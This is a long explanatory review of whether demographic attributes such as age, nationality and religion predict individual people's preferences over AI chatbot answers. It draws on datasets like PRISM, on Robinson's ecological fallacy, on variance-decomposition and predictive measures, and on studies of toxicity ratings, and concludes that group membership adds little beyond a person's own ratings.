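# How well demographic attributes predict an individual's preferences over AI model outputs

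## Preferences, groups and individuals: the question and its terms

People who read two answers from an AI chatbot often disagree about which one is better. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences between social groups. Older people may want something different from younger people, Indians from Italians, and believers from atheists. Demographic attributes are facts that place a person in a social group, such as age, gender, ethnicity, nationality, education and religion. Researchers now collect them alongside people's judgements of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly to find out how much a person's attributes reveal about which answers they prefer. This matters in practice because developers train models on such judgements, and they can often learn a new user's country or age long before they know anything about the user's taste.

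### How researchers record preferences

A rater (anyone who judges texts or model outputs in a study) can give a score, make a choice, or write down what they want. The PRISM dataset contains some of each. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Raters first wrote a short "constitution", a few sentences telling an imagined AI model how to behave, and a description of their own values. In each conversation, they typed an opening message, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that raters would not anchor on it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. After each conversation, raters wrote what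 had been good, bad or missing.

Scores hold more information than choices because they show how strongly someone prefers an answer. A researcher can turn scores into a ranking but cannot recover the scores from it. However, people use sliders differently. One rater may score answers around 80 and another around 50, while both score the same answer highest. Their shared favourite is what matters for deciding which answer to give them.

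Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the rater only picks the better of two outputs or calls a tie. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) showed 23,404 people in the US and UK two unnamed models side by side. Each message went to both models, and the rater chose a winner after at least three exchanges. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had raters in five countries choose the best of four answers for Meta's Community Alignment dataset. The raters gave written reasons for 44% of their judgements.

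None of these methods measures taste neutrally. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, leaned towards the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way, by 2.3 points. The conversations differed as well as the people, so the gap can't be attributed to taste alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the role matters too, because someone voting on a website picks what they like, while a paid rater in a study about values may judge more sternly. The same kinds of differences could distort comparisons between national samples.

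Most training methods need only pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a method in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer in a pair people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, combines the two steps into one.

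A standard reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater. This makes it a pooled model, with one set of preferences for everybody. Sometimes leaving out the rater does no harm. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes its running example from PRISM, where a rater asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes, and the rater preferred that answer. Knowing the rater's age or religion would probably not improve a prediction here. Attributes can only help where people disagree, which is why Kirk and colleagues steered many of the PRISM conversations towards values and controversy.

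The attributes vary from study to study. Kirk and colleagues asked for age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, command of English, country of birth and country of residence. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers later sorted the replies into categories. Petrova and colleagues recruited by country, ethnicity, political affiliation and three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over). Political affiliation partly summarizes a person's opinions, so it is closer than age to the preferences researchers want to predict, and it makes sense to count it separately.

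### Three questions about groups

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three questions: whether groups differ in their average preferences, how much of the variation between people lies between groups rather than within them, and whether knowing someone's group improves predictions of that person's preferences.

Coriander (cilantro) shows how far apart the answers can be. Some people find the herb fresh and citrusy, while others think it tastes of soap. Mauer and El-Sohemy (2012), in *Prevalence of cilantro (Coriandrum sativum) disliking among different ethnocultural groups*, asked young adults in Toronto to rate it from 1 to 9. Among those who had tried it, 21% of East Asian participants disliked it, compared with 17% of white and 7% of South Asian participants. Chance is a very poor explanation for differences that large in a sample of well over a thousand, so the groups do differ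 on average.

Suppose a host has to guess whether a guest likes coriander. Knowing nothing about the guest, the host should guess yes, because of the 1,031 people in the three largest groups who had tried it, 637 (62%) liked it. If the host learns that the guest is East Asian, "yes" is still the best guess, because 53% of that group liked coriander, 26% were neutral and 21% disliked it. The same is true if the guest is white (64% liked it) or South Asian (75%). Learning which of these groups the guest belongs to never changes the host's guess, so the host is right exactly as often as before.

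In the same counts, about 1.5% of the variance in dislike, treated as a yes-or-no trait, lies between the three groups. Nearly all the disagreement about coriander is therefore among people whom the study places in the same group.

Knowing the group is still useful. It would help a caterer feeding a thousand guests to know whether to expect 70 or 210 who dislike coriander. The group also changes the odds for a single guest, and if serving the wrong dish would ruin the evening, it may be worth asking about coriander at a 21% risk but not at 7%. The categories are also crude. "East Asian" in this study covers Thai and Vietnamese participants, whose cuisines may use more coriander, as well as Chinese, Japanese and Korean participants. A finer division might predict better. But the host could also just ask the guest, and the answer would settle a question that the ethnic category barely helps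 to answer.

### Robinson and the ecological fallacy

Social scientists met a more severe version of this problem long before chatbots. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson used the 1930 US census to study how being born abroad related to illiteracy. Robinson first compared the 48 states and found a correlation of −0.526 between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises.) States with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, and a careless reader would conclude that immigrants read better than the native-born.

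They did not. Across individuals the correlation was +0.118. The census counts in the paper put illiteracy at about 9.9% among the foreign-born and 3.1% among the native-born. The state figures pointed the wrong way because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. (Researchers who rechecked Robinson's state data in 2011 arrived at −0.46, which is a little weaker and has the same sign.)

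The individual figures show the same pattern as the coriander example. Foreign-born people were three times as likely as native-born people to be illiterate, but nine in ten could read, so "literate" was still the best guess for any one of them.

Group figures can exaggerate how strongly two traits are related among individuals, even when they get the direction right. Robinson also correlated race with illiteracy, at a time when Black Americans had far worse access to schooling. For the same population, the correlation was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine large regions. It rose because averaging over larger areas removed more of the variation among the people inside them.

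Robinson gave the exact relation between the two levels. Rearranged, it reads:

$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y \, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_e$ the correlation across area averages, and $r_w$ the average correlation among people within the same area. The two $\eta$ terms measure how strongly each trait clusters by area, from 0 (every area has the same average) to 1 (everyone in an area is alike). If both are 0.2, a state-level correlation of −0.5 contributes −0.02 to the individual correlation, and the rest comes from the correlation within states. A strong correlation among area averages can therefore occur with almost any correlation among individuals. Robinson concluded that group correlations "cannot" substitute for individual ones.

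The mistake later became known as the ecological fallacy, "ecological" because the units were areas. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) applied the concept to people who rate text. They point out that white raters may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but that this does not mean every white rater is.

This is a looser use of the term than Robinson's. Robinson showed that a correlation between group averages can have the opposite sign from the correlation between individuals. The warning about raters is that even a real difference between groups may predict little about a given member. Both errors are possible with AI preferences. If raters in more religious countries preferred more cautious answers, religious people might still not prefer caution, since something else about those countries could be responsible.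 And even if religious people did prefer caution on average, a particular believer might not.

### What depends on the answer

The question matters in practice for group customisation, which adapts a model's behaviour to the user's demographic or national group instead of to the user's own preferences. This can be as simple as adding a line of text to the model's instructions. In one condition of an experiment in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the standing instructions included details such as the user's age, gender and employment status, and the model had to infer from these what the user might like. One other condition added a summary of the preferences the user had stated and shown in earlier conversations, and another adjusted the model itself using that user's past ratings. Only the condition that relied on demographics alone depends on group membership predicting an individual's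 preferences.

Zhang and colleagues give an example where adapting to a user's community might help. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One community of users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and another would prefer a secular reply about giving healing time. A pooled model with a single style will disappoint one of them. A developer who knows which community a user comes from could adapt the reply to it. Whether that would be considerate depends on how many members of the religious community actually want the religious reply, and on whether the developer can tell who they are.

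There are decent reasons to expect demographics to help predict preferences. Orlikowski and colleagues review earlier research on offensive language, which found that raters from some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tend to judge attacks on their own group as more toxic. This makes sense because experience shapes what people notice and mind, and experience differs by age, country and religion. Petrova and colleagues argue that a single overall ranking of models hides real differences between populations. Demographics are also useful for new users, who have no history, because even a weak clue is better than none. Despite their warnings, Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group attributes can serve as base rates, which are starting guesses that later evidence can correct.

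There is also reason to expect demographic attributes to predict preferences poorly. Attitudes, moral values and psychological traits may all affect how someone judges a text, and two people of the same age, sex and nationality can differ in all of these. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a model given a demographic description can fall back on stereotypes, which changes its behaviour without bringing it closer to what the user wants. They consider demographic categories useful for defining a population and checking how well a model serves it, but a poor basis for assuming that the group has one viewpoint.

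The two camps could both be right, because much of the case for paying attention to groups concerns averages and much of the case against it concerns individuals. They do disagree about whether better categories would make individual preferences predictable. Perhaps age or religion alone predicts little, but being a young, religious, conservative woman predicts a good deal. This idea is reasonable but hard to test, because each added attribute leaves fewer people in each group. Crossing the age bands, ethnic groups and political affiliations that Petrova and colleagues used in the two countries gives 96 combinations. Divided evenly, their 23,404 participants would come to about 240 people per combination, while the 28 models they compared form 378 pairs.

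## How the predictive power of an attribute is measured

Two people can score the same answer differently because they want different things, because one scores more harshly, or because one was tired at the time. Only the first reason is useful for deciding which answer to give each person. To separate the three, researchers model each rating as a sum of parts and estimate how much each part varies.

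### The parts of a rating

Suppose rater $r$, a member of group $g$, scores output $i$. The score is

$$y_{ri} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_g + \gamma_{gi} + \rho_r + \tau_{ri} + \varepsilon_{ri}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all scores. The other terms are deviations from that average:

- $\alpha_i$ is the item effect, or how much better people in general like this output than the average output.
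- $\beta_g$ is the overall group difference, or how much higher or lower the group scores everything.
- $\gamma_{gi}$ is the group-by-item difference, or how much the group likes this particular output beyond what the first two terms predict.
- $\rho_r$ is the rater effect, or how generous this person is compared with the rest of the group.
- $\tau_{ri}$ is the rater-by-item effect, or this person's own liking for the output, which the group does not share.
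- $\varepsilon_{ri}$ is noise, or whatever would change if the same person scored the same output again.

If raters over 55 score every answer five points higher than younger raters do, that is an overall group difference. If they also give short answers an extra ten points, that is a group-by-item difference. Only the group-by-item difference gives a developer a reason to show them shorter answers.

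In a pairwise comparison, the rater acts on the difference between two scores:

$$y_{ri} - y_{rj} = (\alpha_i - \alpha_j) + (\gamma_{gi} - \gamma_{gj}) + (\tau_{ri} - \tau_{rj}) + (\varepsilon_{ri} - \varepsilon_{rj})$$

The overall group difference and the rater effect cancel because they add the same amount to both outputs, so only the by-item terms and noise determine which output wins. Reward models usually share this property. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that output $i$ beats output $j$ is $\sigma(R_i - R_j)$, where $R$ is an output's reward and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this probability.

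Subtraction doesn't remove every difference in how people use a scale. One rater might score three answers 40, 50 and 60, and another 10, 50 and 90. They agree on the order, but an analysis of the raw scores would count the wider spread as rater-by-item variation. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a reanalysis of PRISM, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) dealt with this by dividing each person's ratings by that person's typical spread. Comparisons can be affected by the order in which answers appear. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that language models acting as judges picked a system 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first.

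Psychologists who study taste in faces, voices and art use the same decomposition, but they disagree about what the rater effect means. Someone who gives every painting a high score may enjoy paintings more or may just use the top of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* treats the rater effect as ambiguous and infers personal taste only from the rater-by-item part. *Warm, lively, rough?* describes two versions of a "beholder index", which measures how much of the variation comes from personal taste. One version leaves the rater effect out, and the other counts it as taste. The dispute hardly matters for choices between two outputs, because the rater effect applies equally to both and cancels out.

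### A worked example

In an invented data set, items account for 40% of the total variance, the overall group difference for 1%, group-by-item differences for 3%, raters for 12%, rater-by-item differences for 24% and noise for 20%. How much do demographics explain?

| What the figure describes | Calculation | Share due to demographics |
|---|---|---|
| All variation in the scores | (1 + 3) / 100 | 4% |
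| Stable variation between people | (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 12 + 24) | 10% |
| Variation in which outputs people favour | 3 / (3 + 24) | 11% |

All three figures are correct, so people can quote whichever suits their argument, such as the 4% to play down demographics or the 11% to sell customisation by group. The 11% is the relevant figure for customisation because it excludes noise, general quality and generosity, none of which customisation could use.

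The 4% also depends on which outputs the researchers included. If they added gibberish that everyone hated, the item part might rise from 40 to 80. Demographics would then explain 4 parts in 140, or 2.9%, even though nobody's taste had changed. The other two figures would stay the same.

Still, explaining 11% of the variation in taste does not mean predicting 11% more choices. If all the effects follow normal distributions and a predictor knows some of them exactly, it picks the winner of a random pair with probability

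$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

where $s$ is the share of the variance in score differences that the predictor knows. The parts that survive subtraction are 40, 3, 24 and 20, which add up to 87. A pooled model that knows only the item effects has $s = 40/87$ and gets 73.7% of choices right. Adding the group-by-item differences raises that to 74.8%. Adding each person's own taste as well raises it to 84.1%. So knowing the group captures about a tenth of the possible improvement, which agrees with the 11%, but in practice the developer gains one extra correct prediction per hundred.

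### The noise ceiling

The 84.1% is the noise ceiling of the invented data. No predictor could do better, because the remaining errors come from people's own inconsistency. Raters who repeated their comparisons would pick the same winner less often, 78.0% of the time, because noise would affect both attempts, while a perfect predictor has to match only one noisy choice.

The best available figures on how consistently people choose between real chatbot answers come from a very small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons between answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

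These repeat rates give bounds on the ceiling. Suppose that in every pair a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$. Two attempts then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p = 0.8$, so the best predictor would be right 80% of the time. If some pairs are clear and others are coin flips, the ceiling is lower, and it could be as low as 68%. When Chen and colleagues report that a pooled model put 65.8% of PRISM pairs in the right order, the result looks mediocre next to 100% and a good deal better next to a ceiling somewhere around 70 or 80%. (The two studies used different kinds of pairs, so this is only a rough comparison.)

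People seem to answer more consistently when the options are simpler. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons twice in each of three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, which would put the ceiling on predictive accuracy at roughly 80–94%. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. Simple models also made more errors predicting the people whose answers and decision rules shifted most.

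General wishes are much more stable than single choices. About 22 months after 530 PRISM participants wrote instructions for an ideal AI, Kirk and colleagues showed them those instructions again, and 92% agreed that the instructions still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged people to agree. Still, a person can want factual answers for two years and change their mind within a week about which of two factual answers they prefer.

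Some apparent noise in ratings arises because the question forces raters to pick one option when they find more than one reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate these forced choices from lapses of attention and from genuine differences between raters. Their model assumes that everyone resolves forced choices in the same way. If one group tended to choose "yes" when both answers seemed reasonable and another tended to choose "no", their ratings would differ even if their judgements were the same.

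### The measures researchers report

The most common measure is variance explained, from a mixed-effects regression. Such a model has fixed effects, which here are the coefficients on age, gender and so on, and random effects, which let each text or each rater have its own average. Write $\sigma_f^2$ for the variance of the predictions from the fixed effects, $\sigma_u^2$ for the variance of the random effects and $\sigma_e^2$ for what remains. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, distinguish two versions of R²:

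$$R^2_{\text{marginal}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2} \qquad R^2_{\text{conditional}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Marginal R² is the share of variance explained by the attributes alone. Conditional R² adds the share explained by the texts or raters, so it can be high even when demographics explain nothing.

Even marginal R² can miss part of an attribute's predictive power. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, regressed ratings on facts about the rater, with a random effect for each text. Applied to the invented data, that model would give a marginal R² of 1% and a conditional R² of 41%. It has no term that lets a group favour particular texts, so the group-by-item difference would end up in the unexplained remainder. The model can show whether one group calls more posts offensive than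 another, but it leaves out the group-by-item difference, which is needed for customisation. One remedy is to let attributes interact with features of the text, such as its length. Researchers can also let each rater have a personal weight for such a feature, and Johnson (2014), in *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models*, shows how to compute both kinds of R² for such models.

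A related measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance due to a random effect:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The share of variance an effect explains equals the expected correlation between two ratings that share the same value of that effect. In the invented data, two random people's scores for the same output correlate at about 0.40. The correlation is 0.44 for two members of the same demographic group and 0.80 for one person who scores everything twice. Members of the same group therefore agree with each other only slightly more than random people do, and much less than a person agrees with their own earlier scores.

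When both the attribute and the judgement are categories, such as country and preferred answer, researchers often use Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\, c-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgements, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of rows and columns in the table of counts. The $\chi^2$ statistic is the sum of $(O - E)^2 / E$ over all cells, where $O$ is a cell's actual count and $E$ is the count expected if group and choice were unrelated. V runs from 0 (no association) to 1. In a two-by-two table, $V^2$ is the share of variance explained, so a V of 0.2 corresponds to only 4% of the variance.

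Gain in held-out accuracy is closer to what a developer wants to know:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{output and attribute}) - \text{Acc}(\text{output alone})$$

Researchers fit one predictive model with the attribute and one without it, then compare their accuracy on data not used to fit either. Accuracy is easy to understand but insensitive, because it stays the same when an attribute changes the predicted probabilities but never the most likely answer.

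Usable information avoids that problem by scoring the probabilities a model assigns, as well as its best guess. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced the idea, and Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, adapted it to raters. If $Y$ is the rating, $X$ the text and $D$ a fact about the rater, then

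$$I_{\mathcal V}(D \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, D)$$

Each $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any model in a chosen family $\mathcal V$ can reach. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose. To estimate the difference, Sorensen and colleagues trained a language model twice on half the raters, once with and once without the fact, and compared the average losses on the other half.

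Two invented cases show how these measures can diverge. In each, two groups of 100 people choose between answers A and B.

| | A chosen by 60% and 40% | A chosen by 80% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing the group | 10 points | 0 points |
| Usable information | 0.029 bits | 0.035 bits |

The association is slightly stronger in the second case, but accuracy does not improve, because A is the best guess for both groups. Usable information still reflects the shift in the odds.

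Usable information includes only what the models in a chosen family can extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is of no use to a reader who can't decrypt it. A low figure for demographics may therefore mean that the attributes carry little information, or that the models in the family are too weak to extract it. R² has the same limitation because, as Xu and colleagues prove, before normalisation it is the special case of usable information in which the family contains only linear models with a fixed amount of normally distributed error.

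### Ways to get the wrong answer

Statistical significance is easy to misread as predictive power, because a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) describes POPQUORN, a study in which 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive online comments were. Hispanic or Latino raters scored comments 0.41 points lower than the reference group on a five-point scale, with a p-value below 0.001, but Hu and Collier found that demographics explained 2.9% of the variance in the same ratings. With 13,000 independent ratings, a difference between two equally sized groups becomes significant at the usual 5% level once it explains about 0.03% of the variance. Many of the ratings aren't independent, since each person gave dozens. A regression that ignores this counts fifty scores from one harsh rater as fifty independent pieces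 of evidence about that rater's group.

Separating taste from noise requires repeated ratings. If everyone scores every output only once, $\tau_{ri}$ and $\varepsilon_{ri}$ always appear together, and no statistical method can separate them. Anand had each judge score everything three times for this reason. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same point about human raters. In the invented data, a single round of ratings would leave 44 parts of unexplained individual variation, which a researcher could attribute entirely to personal taste or entirely to noise without contradicting the data.

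This problem affects real ratings of AI outputs. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that several language models had produced for the same sentences. Differences between the raters' overall rating levels accounted for 29.1% of the variance among the random factors, rater-by-sentence differences for 22.9%, and the residual for 32.6%. The paper's formula has no separate term for noise, so the residual would combine noise with any liking a rater had for one model's emojis on one sentence. These shares are rough because there were only three raters, but they show that an analysis can leave a large part of the variance unresolved.

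Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each person rewarded features such as length, and split the variation into a part that stayed with the person and a part that changed between conversations. For most features, the changing part was at least as large as the stable part. The changing part can include real preferences, such as wanting a long answer about tax and a short one about dinner, but a fact about the person alone will not predict them.

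Adding attributes creates the opposite danger of finding patterns that aren't there. A regression with $k$ useless predictors, fitted to one score from each of $n$ people, will on average appear to explain $k/(n-1)$ of the variance. The 96 combinations of age, ethnicity, politics and country in Petrova and colleagues' study require 95 predictors, so with 1,000 people they would appear to explain 9.5% even if none of them mattered. Cramér's V is inflated in a similar way. If 200 people from 20 countries choose between two answers at random, V will be around 0.3.

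Testing on held-out data exposes such patterns, provided that researchers hold out people and not just ratings. With 20 attributes and about 1,400 raters, as in Sorensen and colleagues' version of PRISM, many combinations of attributes will belong to only one person. A model that has already seen some of that person's ratings can use the combination to identify them, and its accuracy will look like evidence that demographics predict preferences. When Chen and colleagues tested on people the model had never seen, adding demographics and experience with language models to the pooled model lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. In theory, usable information can't be negative, because the best model can ignore a useless attribute, but a model trained on limited data often fails to do so.

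Simple models can understate how well attributes predict preferences, because they miss the effects of combinations. Suppose young women and older men like an answer that older women and young men dislike. On average, men and women like it equally, and so do young and old people. A linear regression on age and gender would show no effect of either, even though the combination predicts everyone's reaction. Hu and Collier call their own regression a "weak baseline" because it omits combinations like this. More flexible models can detect them, but can also fit patterns that arose by chance, so testing on held-out data matters more as models become more flexible.

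Attributes also overlap, which makes it hard to give each one its due. Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2021), in *partR2*, measure the unique contribution of a predictor by removing it from the model and recording how much explained variance disappears:

$$R^2_{\text{part}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{f,\,\text{full}} - \sigma^2_{f,\,\text{reduced}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}$$

If religion alone explains 3% of the variance, nationality alone explains 3%, and the two together explain 4%, then each has a unique share of 1%. The other two percentage points are shared, so the unique share understates how much each attribute explains on its own.

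The fairest single check compares real groups with random ones. The researcher shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters while keeping each person's ratings fixed, refits the model, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The random groups have the same sizes and number of attributes as the real ones, so overfitting and the name-tag effect inflate both results equally. If real profiles explain 4% of the variance and shuffled ones explain 3% on average, demographics account for about one percentage point. Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test on people's stated priorities for AI answers, such as factuality or creativity, reassigning the priorities 1,000 times. People's own priorities were not reliably better than reassigned ones at predicting which measured text features they rewarded (p = 0.17).

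The test's conclusions depend on how the shuffle is done. Shuffling individual ratings instead of whole people would break up each rater's habits and make almost any real grouping look predictive. Shuffling profiles only among people in the same country tests whether age, gender and religion add predictive power once nationality is known.

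## Ratings of offensive and unsafe text

Most of the early evidence comes from people scoring single texts, not choosing between chatbot answers. Crowdworkers rated tweets, Reddit comments and work emails for toxicity, irony or politeness, and later judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. These ratings don't translate directly into preferences. If one group calls everything slightly more offensive, that counts as a demographic effect here, although it would cancel out in a pairwise comparison. (It still matters for some decisions. A filter that hides everything above a fixed level of offensiveness will hide too little for a strict group and too much for a lenient one.)

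### How much attributes explain

Hu and Collier made one of the broadest early comparisons in 2024. They fitted their regression, with its fixed effects for facts about the rater and a random effect for each text, to ten sets of ratings. The marginal and conditional R² for each data set divide the variance into three parts:

| What people rated | Known about the raters | Due to attributes | Due to the text | Due to neither |
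|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Social acceptability (mostly US crowdworkers) | Demographics | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets (US crowdworkers) | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
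| Social bias | Demographics | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets (volunteers) | Demographics | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Social acceptability (volunteers) | Demographics | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

According to the paper's text, attributes account for 1.4% to 10.6% of the variation in ratings, but the lowest figure in its table is 0.5%. The median is a little over 3%. Differences between the comments being rated account for far more, from 20% to 73%, because people largely agree that some comments are worse than others.

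This comparison puts demographic attributes at a slight disadvantage, because no fact about a rater can explain why one comment is worse than another. Attributes explain between 1% and 15% of the variance that is not due to the text. Some of that variance is noise, so they must explain a larger share of the stable disagreement, but we can't tell how much larger without repeated ratings.

Information about raters' attitudes may well help prediction, but it doesn't explain the higher figures on its own. The highest figure comes from a data set whose raters also reported their politics, their media habits, the importance of religion in their lives and whether they considered toxic posts a problem. But the next two come from data sets with standard demographics only, and the other two data sets that recorded attitudes reached just 4.5% and 3.6%.

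Hu and Collier removed one attribute at a time from the regressions for four data sets and recorded how far R² fell. The largest drop, 2.7 percentage points, came from removing country of residence from the irony data, where the raters came from five countries. In the toxicity data with 15 attributes, R² fell by 2.4 points when race was removed, 1.8 for political affiliation and 0.4 for gender.

These figures come from the same ratings that Hu and Collier used to fit the regressions, so some of the explained variance may be due to chance. When they refitted the model to a sample of 600 from the data with 15 attributes, the share of variance explained by attributes rose from 10.6% to about 20%. In a similar sample from data with three attributes, it fell from 4.5% to about 3%. This difference is a hint of overfitting, which grows with the number of attributes.

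For comparison, Hu and Collier ran a similar regression on how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, and it explained 71.9% of the variance. However, the predictors included the voters' attitudes and behaviour, so this does not show that age, race and education alone predict votes nearly as well. The voters also all answered the same question, so none of the variance was due to differences between texts. This can't explain the gap, because even when the variance due to the text is excluded, the highest figure for the ten rating sets is only about 15%. Hu and Collier suggest that polarisation makes votes predictable, whereas judging a hateful tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation.

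### Adding groups to a model of individual raters

A regression like this assumes that each attribute shifts every rating by the same amount, so it can miss a lot. Orlikowski and colleagues had already tried a more flexible approach in 2023, using neural networks to predict each rater's judgement of each comment.

They used part of the toxicity dataset that produced Hu and Collier's highest figure. Their sample contained 111,780 ratings of 22,360 comments by 5,002 Americans. They reduced the five-point scores to "toxic" or "non-toxic". In their baseline model, a shared language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a separate final layer for each rater used those numbers to predict that rater's label. With about 22 ratings per person, each final layer could learn something about its rater's habits.

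Orlikowski and colleagues then added a layer for each demographic group between these stages. They built separate versions for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. In the gender version, all women's predictions passed through one layer and all men's through another before reaching the individual layers. If women shared a way of reading comments, their layer could learn it from thousands of ratings, and each woman's own layer would only need to learn how she differed.

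Extra layers can improve a model even if the groups mean nothing, so the researchers also trained a control version with people shuffled among the groups.

They scored the predictions with macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here and gives the rarer label as much weight as the more common one. Each test used only comments that the raters' layers had not been trained on.

| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With random groups |
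|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

For most groups, including those not shown here, the random version had the highest average score, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap in this table, for non-binary people, means little because there were only 23 of them and their scores varied by six or seven points between runs.

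This is good evidence that knowing a person's group adds little once a model has been trained on some of that person's own ratings. It is much weaker evidence about people whose ratings the model wasn't trained on, because the baseline could have learned from each rater's own ratings whatever the group would have added. The comments also covered toxicity in general, and Orlikowski and colleagues expected group layers to be more useful for comments about the groups in question. They tested one attribute at a time and suggested that combinations might work better.

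### Predicting people the model has never seen

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions for raters who were not in the training data and for combinations of demographic attributes. It combined datasets in which 2,614 Americans rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was, giving 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open language model, to predict each rating, using the same kind of architecture as many reward models.

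Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education in a short line such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". A third set received an arbitrary number identifying the rater instead of these attributes, and a fourth received both. The team trained every version 30 times with different random seeds to distinguish small differences between versions from random variation.

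When the test used new texts but raters the model had already seen, attributes improved the predictions on all five tasks. The arbitrary number improved them much more, even though it contains no information about a rater until the model has seen that rater's ratings. Adding attributes to the number made no substantial difference.

When the test used new raters, demographic attributes barely improved predictions on any task. The raters' identity numbers were useless, as expected, because the model had never seen them before. The attributes' failure is more informative, because a model that had learned from familiar raters how age or education affects judgements should have been able to apply that to new ones.

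To find out what the model had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues compared familiar raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set, such as the only Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree, with familiar raters who had the most common combinations. Attributes helped mainly with the first group and gave no consistent gain for the second. The model seems to have used rare combinations to identify individual raters, much as it used the numbers.

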